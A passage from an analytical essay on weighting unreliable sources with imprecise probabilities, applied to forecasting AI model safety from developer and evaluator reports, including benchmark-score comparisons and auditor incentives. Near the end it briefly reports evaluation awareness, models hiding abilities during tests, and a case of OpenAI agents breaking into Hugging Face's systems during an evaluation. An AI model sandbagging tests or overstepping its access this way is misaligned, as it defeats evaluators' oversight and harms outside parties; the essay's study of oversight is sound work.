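Vallinder's dilemma is a more serious problem for Elkin's position. A person who starts from complete ignorance never learns, while one who starts from a narrower set of probabilities has chosen a prior that the evidence does not dictate, and so can no longer object that exact probabilities go beyond the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences avoids this failure to learn, known as inertia, and that these credences do better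 than exact ones at combining coherence, learning and indifference to how a problem is presented. A forecaster who uses the vacuous prior only to fill in a discounted report can accept Elkin's account of ignorance and still agree with Vallinder that nobody should start from that prior when trying to learn by Bayes' rule.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that intervals are open to the same charge of arbitrariness as exact probabilities. If the evidence is too vague to support 0.75 over 0.75001, it is also too vague to support the interval 0.2 to 0.8 over 0.2 to 0.80001. Using the interval from 0 to 1 would avoid the choice, but it would make nearly all of people's uncertain opinions vacuous, since they rarely know objective chances. A defender could make the boundaries gradual by giving some probabilities in the set more weight than others. Carr argues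 that these weights would be the person's credences about which opinion the evidence supports, and using them to average the probabilities produces an exact probability again.

Carr's alternative is to hold an exact credence while being uncertain whether it is the right one. She compares this to a promise to pay someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers. If the trousers are a borderline case, it may be indeterminate whether the promise applies, but nobody has a duty to pay in some indeterminate way. Similarly, unclear evidence may leave it indeterminate which exact credence is right without requiring an inexact one. Her objection clearly applies to the forecaster's prior of 0.3 to 0.9, because another forecaster might have judged some of the ten models differently. It also applies to the exact reliability weight of 0.6.

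DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of an interval are partly arbitrary but denies that this justifies making every choice arbitrarily. He argues that the weights in Carr's average are often as hard to settle as the original probability, and that averaging hides the person's lack of a good reason to prefer one set of weights. He also argues that intervals allow behaviour that exact credences do not reproduce. Someone at exactly 0.5 must favour a claim after the slightest evidence for it. A likelihood ratio of 1.1, for example, moves them to 0.52. The same evidence moves someone else's interval from 0.3–0.7 to 0.32–0.72, and that person can still reasonably decline to say which way the evidence as a whole points.

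The best evidence against DiGiovanni's view is that skilled forecasters who give exact probabilities for geopolitical events do better than chance, even though the evidence they work from is murky. This suggests that refusing to give a number would waste information. DiGiovanni answers that an imprecise forecast is not a random guess, and that success in geopolitics may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the right degree of precision depend partly on a forecaster's record. Someone who had given exact values of q for many similar models and scored well would have good grounds for replacing the interval of 0.3 to 0.9 with a single number. In the example, nobody properly tested six of the ten comparable models, so forecasts for most of them could not have been scored.

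## Other imprecise models of an unreliable source

Ordinary discounting gives a source one reliability weight and treats its report as uninformative whenever the source is unreliable. This is a poor fit for some developers. A company may be reliable about safe models but not dangerous ones, it may know the truth and misstate it, or its figures may be only slightly wrong. Other models can represent such sources, but most need extra numbers that the forecaster has to justify.

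### Reliability that depends on the true answer

Suppose that the developer would be unreliable half the time if its model were dangerous, since the truth would then be expensive, but only 5% of the time if the model were safe. Mercier and colleagues developed contextual discounting for sources of this kind. It assigns a separate discount rate to each possible answer. Call the rate d if the model is dangerous and s if it is safe. A report that gives S the interval from l to u then becomes an interval

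from (1 − d)·l to 1 − (1 − s)(1 − u)

With d = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the developer's probability of 0.95 for S becomes the interval [0.475, 0.9525]. If the developer had instead given 0.95 to the claim that its model is dangerous, its probability for S would be 0.05, which becomes [0.025, 0.0975].

| Developer's report | Interval for S, ordinary discounting (r = 0.6) | Interval for S, contextual discounting |
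|---|---|---|
| 0.95 that the model is safe | 0.57 to 0.97 | 0.475 to 0.9525 |
| 0.95 that the model is dangerous | 0.03 to 0.43 | 0.025 to 0.0975 |

The formula uses the rate for dangerous models to weaken reports of safety because a report of "safe" rules out danger only if the developer would have been working had the model been dangerous. The forecaster believes this only to degree 0.5, so half of the developer's 0.95 stays on "yes". The other half moves to "either", because a dangerous model could have led to the same report. Similarly, 95% of the developer's 0.05 stays on "no". The final masses are 0.475 on "yes", 0.0475 on "no" and 0.4775 on "either".

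Contextual discounting barely weakens a report against the developer's interest, for the same reason. A report of danger is false only if the model is safe, and the developer of a safe model has little reason to call it dangerous. The Bayesian model of unreliable witnesses also gives such reports more weight, but unlike contextual discounting, it needs a prior probability for S.

When the two rates are equal, the formula reduces to ordinary discounting. The original paper has a misprint in one line of the two-answer case, where the new mass on the second answer should depend on the old mass on the second answer, not the first. The matrix of coefficients printed with that line is correct.

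With more than two answers, contextual discounting can also keep ruling out possibilities that ordinary discounting would allow, such as the helicopter in the sensor example from Mercier and colleagues. Suppose the sensor divides its mass equally between "aeroplane" and "rocket", and is unreliable only when the object is an aeroplane, at a rate of 0.4. Contextual discounting lowers the mass on "rocket" from 0.5 to 0.3 and moves the other 0.2 to "aeroplane or rocket", so the upper probability of a helicopter stays at 0.

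The result depends on how the forecaster divides the answers. Suppose the forecaster splits "dangerous" into "slightly above the threshold" and "far above it", each with a rate of 0.5. The method multiplies these rates as if they were independent pieces of evidence, so the lower probability of S drops from 0.475 to 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.24. Mercier and colleagues provide a version that sets one rate for a whole group of answers, which restores the 0.475. The forecaster should therefore group all the answers that give the developer the same motive to mislead.

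*Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* calls the original method well justified but counterintuitive, especially when there are many possible answers. It proposes attaching each rate to the answer the source tends to overstate. For an exact report on a yes-or-no claim, this only swaps the labels, so a rate of 0.5 for overstating "safe" has the same effect as a rate of 0.5 for being unreliable about dangerous models. A forecaster who uses a published rate needs to know which convention it follows.

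The rates can come from judgement or from past cases with known answers. Mercier and colleagues choose the rates that bring the discounted upper probabilities closest to the truth, measured by squared error. This method can fail badly for AI developers. In the earlier example, a developer gave each of twenty models a 0.95 probability of being safe, and one was dangerous. The method sets both rates to 0 because the reports match the overall frequency of safe models, even though the developer missed the only dangerous one. A second rate is worth adding when the forecaster can identify a cause of one-sided unreliability, such as commercial pressure, and a good average record does not justify setting that rate near 0.

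### Sources that misstate what they know

An uninformed source and a lying one can both make a false report, but they call for different corrections. The book chapter *Quality of Information Sources in Information Fusion* describes Shafer's original rule as dealing only with relevance. *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* (Pichon, Dubois and Denœux, 2012) extends the rule to sources that may lie as well as be irrelevant.

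In the simplest model of lying, an informed but untruthful source declares the opposite of what it knows. If the source is truthful with probability t, its reported probability p becomes

t·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

Suppose the developer certainly knows its model well but is truthful only 60% of the time. Its reported probability of 0.95 then becomes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The result is exact because a lie here reverses the probability, so it still carries information. If the developer always lied, the forecaster could reverse its reports and learn as much as from an honest developer. A source that is truthful half the time is the least useful, because every exact report from it becomes 0.5.

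The 0.59 is near the bottom of the discounted interval of 0.57 to 0.97. Discounting leaves open how likely S is when the developer is unreliable, but the lying model sets that probability at 0.05, the opposite of the developer's claim. The lying model therefore removes more uncertainty than a forecaster can usually justify.

The two kinds of doubt can also occur together. Suppose the developer has a 0.6 chance of being informed and truthful, a 0.2 chance of being informed and lying, and a 0.2 chance of being uninformed. The first two cases contribute 0.57 + 0.01 = 0.58 to the probability of S, and the last contributes anything from 0 to 0.2, so the interval is 0.58 to 0.78.

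An untruthful source in this sense need not intend to deceive. Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015), in *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms*, give the example of Jane, who testifies that a murderer had a beard. Since she last saw the four suspects, the two bearded men have shaved and the other two have grown beards, so anyone looking at them now would have to reverse her testimony. A developer could make the same kind of mistake with a scoring script that counts failures as successes.

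Pichon and colleagues stress that the reversal rule makes a strong assumption, that an untruthful source always states the opposite of what it knows. A developer that did this would call its safe models dangerous, which few companies would do. The rule also handles admitted ignorance poorly, because the opposite of "either" is the empty set. If the evaluator in the running example were truthful with probability 0.9, the rule would assign a mass of 0.02 to the empty set.

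Their finer model lets a source be untruthful about only some answers, and distinguishes false claims that an answer is possible from false claims that it is impossible. This suits a developer that denies a danger it cannot rule out but never invents one. When the developer is lying in this way, a report of "safe" leaves both answers possible, but a report of "dangerous" can still be believed. If the chance of such lying is 0.4, the developer's probability of 0.95 for "safe" becomes the interval from 0.57 to 0.95. Contextual discounting gives the same interval with a rate of 0.4 for dangerous models and 0 for safe ones.

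A forecaster should reverse a report only with evidence that the source reports the opposite of the truth. If the concern is that a company conceals bad news, the one-directional model fits better.

### Errors of limited size

A forecaster may doubt a figure without thinking it might be worthless. *Evaluating uncertainty with Vertical Barrier Models* (Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2024) compares several ways to widen an exact probability p into an interval. The table applies three of them to the developer's figure of 0.95, each with a parameter of 0.4. Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1.

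| Model | Lower probability | Upper probability | Developer's 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination (ordinary discounting) | (1 − ε)p | (1 − ε)p + ε | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| Total variation | p − δ | p + δ | 0.55 to 1 |
| Pari-mutuel | (1 + δ)p − δ | (1 + δ)p | 0.93 to 1 |

ε-contamination assumes that the report has a 0.6 chance of being sound and a 0.4 chance of being worthless. Total variation assumes that the reported probability of any claim is wrong by at most 0.4, in either direction. The pari-mutuel model assumes that the right probability of any claim is at most 1.4 times the reported one. The last assumption applies to danger as well as safety. The developer's 5% risk can therefore rise only to 7%, which keeps the lower probability of S at 0.93.

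The three parameters measure different things, so giving them the same value does not express the same distrust. The differences are clearest for small risks.

| Reported risk | Upper probability, ε-contamination | Upper probability, total variation | Upper probability, pari-mutuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| 5% | 43% | 45% | 7% |
| 1 in a million | about 40% | about 40% | 1.4 in a million |

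When the report gives even odds, ε-contamination and the pari-mutuel model produce the same interval, and total variation produces a much wider one. When the reported risk is one in a million, the pari-mutuel model barely changes it, while the other two allow a risk as high as about 40%. Reducing the lower probability of S to 0.57 requires a parameter of 0.4 for ε-contamination, 0.38 for total variation and 7.6 for the pari-mutuel model.

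Miranda and colleagues explain the differences in terms of betting prices. They treat an event's upper probability as the selling price of a bet on it, and the seller's margin is the amount by which that price exceeds the fair price. Under the pari-mutuel model, the margin is a fixed percentage of the fair price, so it almost vanishes for a very cheap bet, which a seller with fixed costs would not accept. Under total variation, the margin is constant as long as the selling price is below 1. Under ε-contamination, it shrinks as the bet gets more expensive.

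A vertical barrier model combines a minimum price with a percentage margin. Its lower and upper probabilities are

b·p + a and b·p + 1 − (a + b)

within the limits of 0 and 1, where a is zero or negative, b is positive, and their sum is between 0 and 1. All three models in the table are special cases. The name comes from the graph of the upper probability, which starts with a vertical jump from 0 to the minimum price.

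Any vertical barrier model with a + b above 0 is a mixture of a pari-mutuel model, with weight a + b, and complete ignorance. A forecaster can therefore use it to model a source that may be broken and is imprecise even when it works. Suppose the developer has a 0.6 chance of being a working source and, if it is, may understate the risk by a factor of up to two. The lower probability of S is then 0.6 × (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.54. The upper probability is 1, because the pari-mutuel part also allows the risk to be zero. This example corresponds to a = −0.6 and b = 1.2.

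ε-contamination is the best choice when the main worry is that the whole report is unsound. Total variation makes sense if past errors have a known maximum size in percentage points, and the pari-mutuel model if they have a known maximum ratio. For small risks, a forecaster should be especially careful about choosing the pari-mutuel model. A developer that overlooked an entire kind of danger could understate the risk by far more than any ratio observed in its routine estimates.

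### Trust as an opinion

Subjective logic describes an opinion about a claim with four numbers. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1 and correspond to the masses on "yes", "no" and "either". The fourth number, the base rate, is the share of the uncertainty that counts towards the claim when someone needs a single probability:

expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

Trust in a source can be an opinion of the same form. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) describes the trust-discounting rule of Audun Jøsang, who originated the logic. The forecaster multiplies the source's belief and disbelief each by their own belief that the source is trustworthy, and assigns the rest to uncertainty.

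Suppose the forecaster's trust in the developer has a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The report of 0.95 becomes a belief of 0.57, a disbelief of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.40, the same as under ordinary discounting. Dividing the remaining 0.4 differently between disbelief and uncertainty in the trust opinion would not change this result. The base rate plays the role q had earlier, so a base rate of 0.5 gives S an expected probability of 0.77.

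Cerutti and colleagues object to this rule. They require that if a source is absolutely certain of a claim, the recipient's opinion about the claim should equal the recipient's trust in the source. Jøsang's rule doesn't meet this requirement. If the developer were certain that S is true, the rule would give the recipient a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.4, whereas Cerutti and colleagues would keep the disbelief at 0.2, as in the recipient's trust in the developer. In their experiments, their own rules for discounting and merging opinions came about as close to the truth as Jøsang's in expected probability. On a measure that compares whole opinions, their rules came closer in all but one case.

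Which rule is better depends on what trust means. If a disbelief of 0.2 records how often the source's statements turned out false, it is evidence against a new statement, and the requirement is reasonable. If the disbelief means that the source may not be working, turning it into disbelief in S would treat a worthless report as evidence of danger. Discounting uses the second meaning, so the objection does not apply to the weights in the running example.

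For a single report, subjective logic adds only a base rate to ordinary discounting. Its fuller description of trust becomes useful when the forecaster expects to revise that trust. A forecaster who has seen little of a developer's work can record mostly uncertainty, while one who has often caught its mistakes can record mostly disbelief. The first should change their mind about the developer more quickly when new evidence arrives.

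### Confidence measured by stakes

A source can also indicate how firmly it holds its own figures. In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau (1999) attaches confidence weights to lower and upper probabilities. The source imagines a limited betting stake, and the confidence weight of a probability is the largest share of that stake it would risk at the odds that probability implies. The source can give several bounds for one claim, with wider bounds at higher confidence.

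For example, the evaluator in the running example might risk half its stake buying a ticket on S at 0.60, but its whole stake only at 0.40. An opponent can accept either offer in full, or a mixture of the two, but not both in full. If the opponent's probability for S is x, the opponent's expected gain is

0.5 × (1 − x/0.60) from the offer at 0.60

1 − x/0.40 from the offer at 0.40

The two are equal at x = 0.3. An opponent who gives S a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 takes the first offer, and one who gives it less than 0.3 takes the second. The evaluator therefore trades at a safer price when its opponent disagrees strongly and may know something the evaluator does not. Nau defines confidence through stakes for this reason. De Finetti had acknowledged that a better-informed opponent was a problem for his betting method.

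The reliability weight is the forecaster's judgement of the source, but the confidence weights come from the source itself. A developer that wants to look certain can claim full confidence in 0.95 without risking any money, unless the bets are real. Nau points out that even real bets don't measure belief alone, because they also depend on how much money is worth to the bettor in each outcome. If money would be worth twice as much to the developer after a finding of danger, a sincere belief of 0.95 in S would produce a betting price of 0.95 / (0.95 + 2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90.

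Confidence weights are most useful when an expert is willing to give several ranges and has little to gain from the answer. They then show whether the expert's 0.60 is a firm limit or a tentative one. Nau also uses the size of each expert's stake to merge opinions, so contradictions between experts have a measurable cost instead of leaving an empty credal set. For a self-interested developer, the forecaster must still choose a reliability weight.

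### Reliability as a variable in a network

In the models so far, the forecaster settles a source's reliability before using its report. A credal network can treat reliability as an unknown. It is a diagram of connected variables, like a Bayesian network, but with credal sets instead of exact probabilities. Benavoli and Antonucci (2009), in *Aggregating Imprecise Probabilistic Knowledge*, give a simple model of this kind, in which each source has a hidden state, such as reliable or unreliable, and an unreliable source's opinion is vacuous.

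Benavoli and Antonucci test the model on an example by Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives meningitis a probability of 0.99, another gives contusion 0.99, and both give a brain tumour the remaining 0.01. If both doctors are fully reliable, a tumour is certain, since each rules out the other's main diagnosis. Benavoli and Antonucci instead give each doctor a 0.8 chance of being reliable and start with equal probabilities for the three conditions.

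| Assumption about the doctors | Meningitis | Contusion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reliable | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first reliable | 0.45 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.54 |
| At least one unreliable | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Both unreliable | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The forecaster does not know which row applies. But the doctors contradict each other almost completely, so Benavoli and Antonucci infer that at least one is unreliable and conclude that a tumour is the least likely diagnosis. A forecaster could reason the same way if a developer and an evaluator made nearly incompatible claims.

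The model can also be surprisingly cautious. If only the first doctor is reliable, it gives meningitis a lower probability of only 0.45, even though that doctor gives it 0.99. This is because the model first calculates how likely each doctor is to be reliable given each illness, instead of adopting the diagnosis directly, and an unreliable doctor's vacuous opinion makes those probabilities imprecise.

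The forecaster has to supply a lot for this model: the probability that each source is reliable, the source's opinion in each state, the opinion it would hold without knowing its state, and an informative prior of the forecaster's own. Benavoli and Antonucci show that if this prior is vacuous, the final answer is too, which is another case of belief inertia. Their model also assumes that the sources' states are independent once the true answer is fixed.

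This network is too complicated for a single report. It is worth using when several reports involve the same sources and the forecaster wants to revise the sources' estimated reliability when they disagree. The independence assumption is hard to accept for an evaluator that relied on the developer's data, as METR partly did with OpenAI's benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger network could include the shared data as a separate variable, but the forecaster would then have to estimate how often that data is wrong and how each source behaves when it is.

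## Estimating reliability from track records and incentives

The running example gives the developer a reliability weight of 0.6 and the evaluator a weight of 0.9, but a forecaster assessing real companies needs evidence for such numbers. A track record shows how often a source's earlier reports held up when someone checked them. If nobody checked, the forecaster has to consider incentives instead, meaning what the source would gain from a false report and how likely it is to get caught.

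### Matched pairs of test scores

The most direct track record for AI developers comes from cases where a developer and an outsider each publish a score for the same model on the same benchmark. Epoch AI compared such scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, using the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. It divided the gap between each pair of scores by the standard error of its own score to see whether chance could explain the gap. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

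Seven of the eight scores were self-reported. Mistral published no GPQA score for Mistral Large, so for the eighth Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Self-reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
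| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

The mean gap is 1.1 points. If the errors in Epoch AI's seven scores are independent, the standard error of that mean is 1.0 point, so the data are consistent with an average exaggeration of anywhere from zero to about 3 points.

Epoch AI's test could only have detected large exaggerations, because with these standard errors a developer would have had to overstate its score by 4 to 6 points to produce a significant result. The standard errors are probably too large for this comparison. They mostly reflect luck in the choice of questions, and much of that luck cancels out because both parties used the same questions. This would explain why the seven gaps are so similar, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. That spread implies a standard error of 0.4 points for the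 mean gap, which makes the observed mean of 1.1 points hard to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.02). The developers may therefore have overstated their scores slightly. A forecaster can subtract a point before discounting, but this will change few decisions.

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, covers many more scores but reveals less about developers' honesty. It found scores from only one party for 98.2% of its 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, and scores from both the developer and a third party for 180. Scores differed by more than its 5% threshold in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model.

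The paper's finding doesn't show that half of developers' scores are wrong, because some groups contain only scores from outside evaluators. Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact, for instance, gave Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and neither developed the model. The threshold also ignores sampling error. The paper gives a second, much lower figure as well: scores diverged in only 7.2% of the roughly 900 combinations with more than one reporting party. It treats the two figures as equivalent, but they have different denominators.

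Missing details are a bigger problem. For the 180 combinations with both kinds of score, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, while the third parties' entries included 16.6% of them. So when two scores differ, a reader usually can't tell whether someone made an error or the tests used different settings.

A student research project reports a larger bias. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compares 194 matched pairs and finds that self-reported scores are 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). But the project's methodology page, *How We Built This*, gives an example pair with a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical of the overall mean. The project's home page also gives a p-value of 0.29 for the difference in bias between American and Chinese developers, while Donahue's *About This Project* (2026) gives 0.13. The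 project acknowledges 27 problems with its methods, including arbitrary thresholds for outliers. The 5.0 figure is weak evidence until someone resolves these conflicts. If it is correct, the forecaster should subtract 5 points from self-reported scores before discounting them.

### Turning agreements into a weight

Seven agreements in seven pairs suggest a high reliability weight, but seven is a small number. Peter Walley proposed a method for such cases in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), called the imprecise Dirichlet model. It starts with a set of priors for the long-run rate of agreement. Each prior has its own average, t, and all of them have the same strength, s, which works like a number of imaginary earlier observations. After n agreements in N pairs, a prior with average t gives the next pair a probability of agreement of

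(n + s·t) / (N + s)

Letting t take every value between 0 and 1 produces the bounds

lower: n / (N + s)

upper: (n + s) / (N + s)

Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2. With s = 2, seven agreements out of seven give a weight between 7/9 ≈ 0.78 and 1. When a report is discounted towards ignorance, only the lowest weight affects the result, so the developer's 0.95 becomes an interval from 0.74 to 0.96. With s = 1, the lowest weight is 0.875 and the interval is 0.83 to 0.96.

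Before any observations, the model gives the rate of agreement an interval from 0 to 1. The model avoids belief inertia because each prior in the set has only the weight of a limited number of imaginary observations, so enough real observations outweigh it.

The weight depends heavily on what counts as an agreement. Each of the following definitions is defensible for Epoch AI's seven pairs.

| Scores agree if they differ by at most | Agreements | Weight (s = 2) | Developer's 0.95 becomes |
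|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7 of 7 | 0.78 to 1 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 2 points | 6 of 7 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 1 point | 3 of 7 | 0.33 to 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.98 |

The forecaster should choose the definition before looking at the gaps and base it on the decision at hand. A 2-point difference matters if the danger threshold is 1 point away, but not if it is 20 points away. The forecaster should also leave out pairs of scores obtained under different settings, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on GPQA Diamond, which differ by ten points. Counting that pair as a disagreement would reduce the weight's lower bound from 0.78 to 0.70.

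The seven pairs also come from seven different developers, so using all of them assumes that the developer in question resembles the others. A forecaster who doubts this and uses only that developer's pair has one agreement in one pair, which gives a weight from 0.33 to 1. Three agreements in three would support the running example's weight of 0.6, and the evaluator's 0.9 would require eighteen in eighteen.

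A more serious difficulty is that the reliability weight is the probability that a source is working, and a source that isn't working may still agree with an outsider by luck. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) proved in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that models of this kind can stop learning when the observations are imperfect signs of the thing of interest. Here, under a prior that makes it almost certain that the developer never works, all seven agreements can be attributed to luck. If every such prior is allowed, the lowest weight falls back to 0.

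The forecaster can avoid this by excluding extreme priors, but this requires an assumption. Suppose half of unreliable reports would agree anyway, and the forecaster excludes priors with an average below 0.1. The lowest weight after seven agreements is then about 0.46. The 0.78 figure assumes that an unreliable developer would never have matched Epoch AI's score.

### Scoring stated probabilities

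Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), takes account of how confident a source was, which counting agreements does not. Analysts ask experts seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert judges to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. He multiplies it by a score that rewards narrow ranges, and he gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

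Suppose that two developers each give ranges for ten seed questions. For the first developer, one correct answer falls below the low value, four fall in the lower middle range, five fall in the upper middle range, and none falls above the high value. Its calibration score is about 0.68. The second developer's ranges are too narrow, and the corresponding counts are three, two, two and three. Its score is about 0.002, so it would get almost no weight.

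The calibration score measures statistical fit, and Cooke's final weights are shares in an average, so neither is a reliability weight. The scores are better used to check whether a developer's stated probabilities can be taken literally. This check would require developers to publish, before outsiders run their tests, ranges for the scores they expect those tests to produce.

Weights can also change as results come in. Bolger (2016), in *Reliability Updating in Linear Opinion Pooling for Multiple Decision Makers*, studies people who share opinions, observe the outcomes of their decisions and then adjust the weight they give each neighbour. Such updating works only if outcomes arrive often enough to learn from.

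### When nobody learns the truth

Patterns of agreement can reveal something about reliability even if the right answers are never known. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates*, using several doctors' assessments of the same patients.

A simple version works for yes-or-no claims. Suppose that a source is always right when working and right half the time when not, and that sources make their errors independently. A source with weight r is then right with probability (1 + r)/2, and two sources agree with probability

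(1 + r₁r₂) / 2

Suppose that a developer and two evaluators have given opinions on many claims. The developer agrees with each evaluator 77% of the time, and the evaluators agree with each other 90.5% of the time. The products of the weights are then 0.54, 0.54 and 0.81, and the developer's weight is

√(0.54 × 0.54 / 0.81) = 0.6

The same calculation gives each evaluator 0.9, so these rates of agreement would support the weights in the running example even if no one learned which claims were true.

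With only one evaluator, the forecaster knows only that the product of the two weights is 0.54. The evaluator's weight can't exceed 1, so the developer's must be at least 0.54, and that lower bound is enough for discounting.

The calculation is unreliable if the sources share errors. Suppose that the first evaluator relies on the developer's data, and this raises their rate of agreement from 77% to 82%. The developer's estimated weight rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and the first evaluator's from 0.90 to 0.98, while the weight of the evaluator who worked independently falls from 0.90 to 0.83. If the first evaluator and the developer agreed more than about 83% of the time, the formula would give that evaluator a weight above 1, which would clearly signal a problem, but less copying would produce no such signal. The concern is realistic, since METR used OpenAI's benchmark scores in its judgement of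 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why accurate scores may not mean accurate safety claims

A developer may report benchmark scores accurately because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. A claim that a model is below a danger threshold is usually harder to check, and withdrawing it would usually hurt the developer more.

A developer and an outside evaluator can get the same score on a programming benchmark and both overestimate the model's ability if it saw the problems in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the models it examined had seen at least some of that benchmark's problems and solutions in training, and that those that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it.

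Comparing matched pairs also cannot reveal selective disclosure, because every published figure may be correct. A commentary by Live in the Future on a US government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 contrasts a 91% score on graduate-level science questions with a 33-point gap in abstract reasoning. Anyone who saw only the science score would be misled about the model, even if the score was accurate.

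Medicine has better data on the effect. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what later appeared in journals. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared with the outcome made to look positive, and only 3 appeared as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the real share was 51%.

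A forecaster can sometimes treat an omission as evidence. Suppose that developers publish a certain hacking test for 90% of safe models but only 30% of dangerous ones. If a developer leaves the test out, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that its model is safe from 0.50 to 0.125. This works only if publishing the test is normal practice, because an omission is weak evidence when few developers publish it.

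Sponsorship can affect research even when its methods look sound. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. An AI developer's report can therefore deserve less weight even if its methods section is sound.

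The best evidence on incentives comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, arranged independent measurements of the same plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but about 59% did. Auditors therefore passed at least 88% of the plants that exceeded the limit. A pass should have raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to no more than 44%.

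For a randomly chosen group of plants, Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their measurements and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report an offending reading as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that auditors measuring the same things can be almost worthless or fairly reliable depending on how they are assigned, paid and checked. Because the changes were made together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

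AI developers publishing benchmark scores resemble the rechecked auditors, because Epoch AI and others can repeat the tests. For many safety claims they are closer to the usual system, because the company runs the tests, has the most to lose from a bad result, and may face no later check. So the forecaster should not carry the weight of 0.78 over to S unchanged. One way to adjust it is to multiply it by the lowest defensible probability that the developer's accuracy on benchmarks extends to claims like S. A probability of 0.77 gives

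0.78 × 0.77 ≈ 0.60

which is the developer's weight in the running example. The 0.77 is a judgement, and someone who thinks the Gujarat auditors are the closer parallel would choose a much lower number.

### The reliability of external evaluators

External evaluators also have incentives and blind spots, and the Gujarat auditors were outsiders too, so formal independence alone does not justify a weight of 0.9.

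Access has been the most common limit on external evaluations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A model can do harm inside the company long before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

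Money can compromise an evaluator more subtly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that hopes for further contracts has much the same incentive as an auditor that a factory can replace.

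Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The correction for this belongs in the interval rather than in the reliability weight. Suppose the evaluator in the running example ignored the problem when it estimated its chance of exposing a dangerous model at between one in three and three in four. If such a model would recognise the tests and hide its abilities one time in five, the chance of exposure drops to between 0.27 and 0.60, and the interval for S falls from 0.60–0.80 to 0.58–0.71.

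No evaluator has a record of eighteen confirmed judgements about danger thresholds, so a weight of 0.9 has to rest mainly on the conditions under which the evaluator works. That weight is easier to defend if the evaluator chooses its own tests, sees the developer's internal results, takes no money from the developer and can publish without permission. An evaluator that lacks most of these deserves a lower weight, perhaps no higher than the developer's.

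### Evaluators inside the companies

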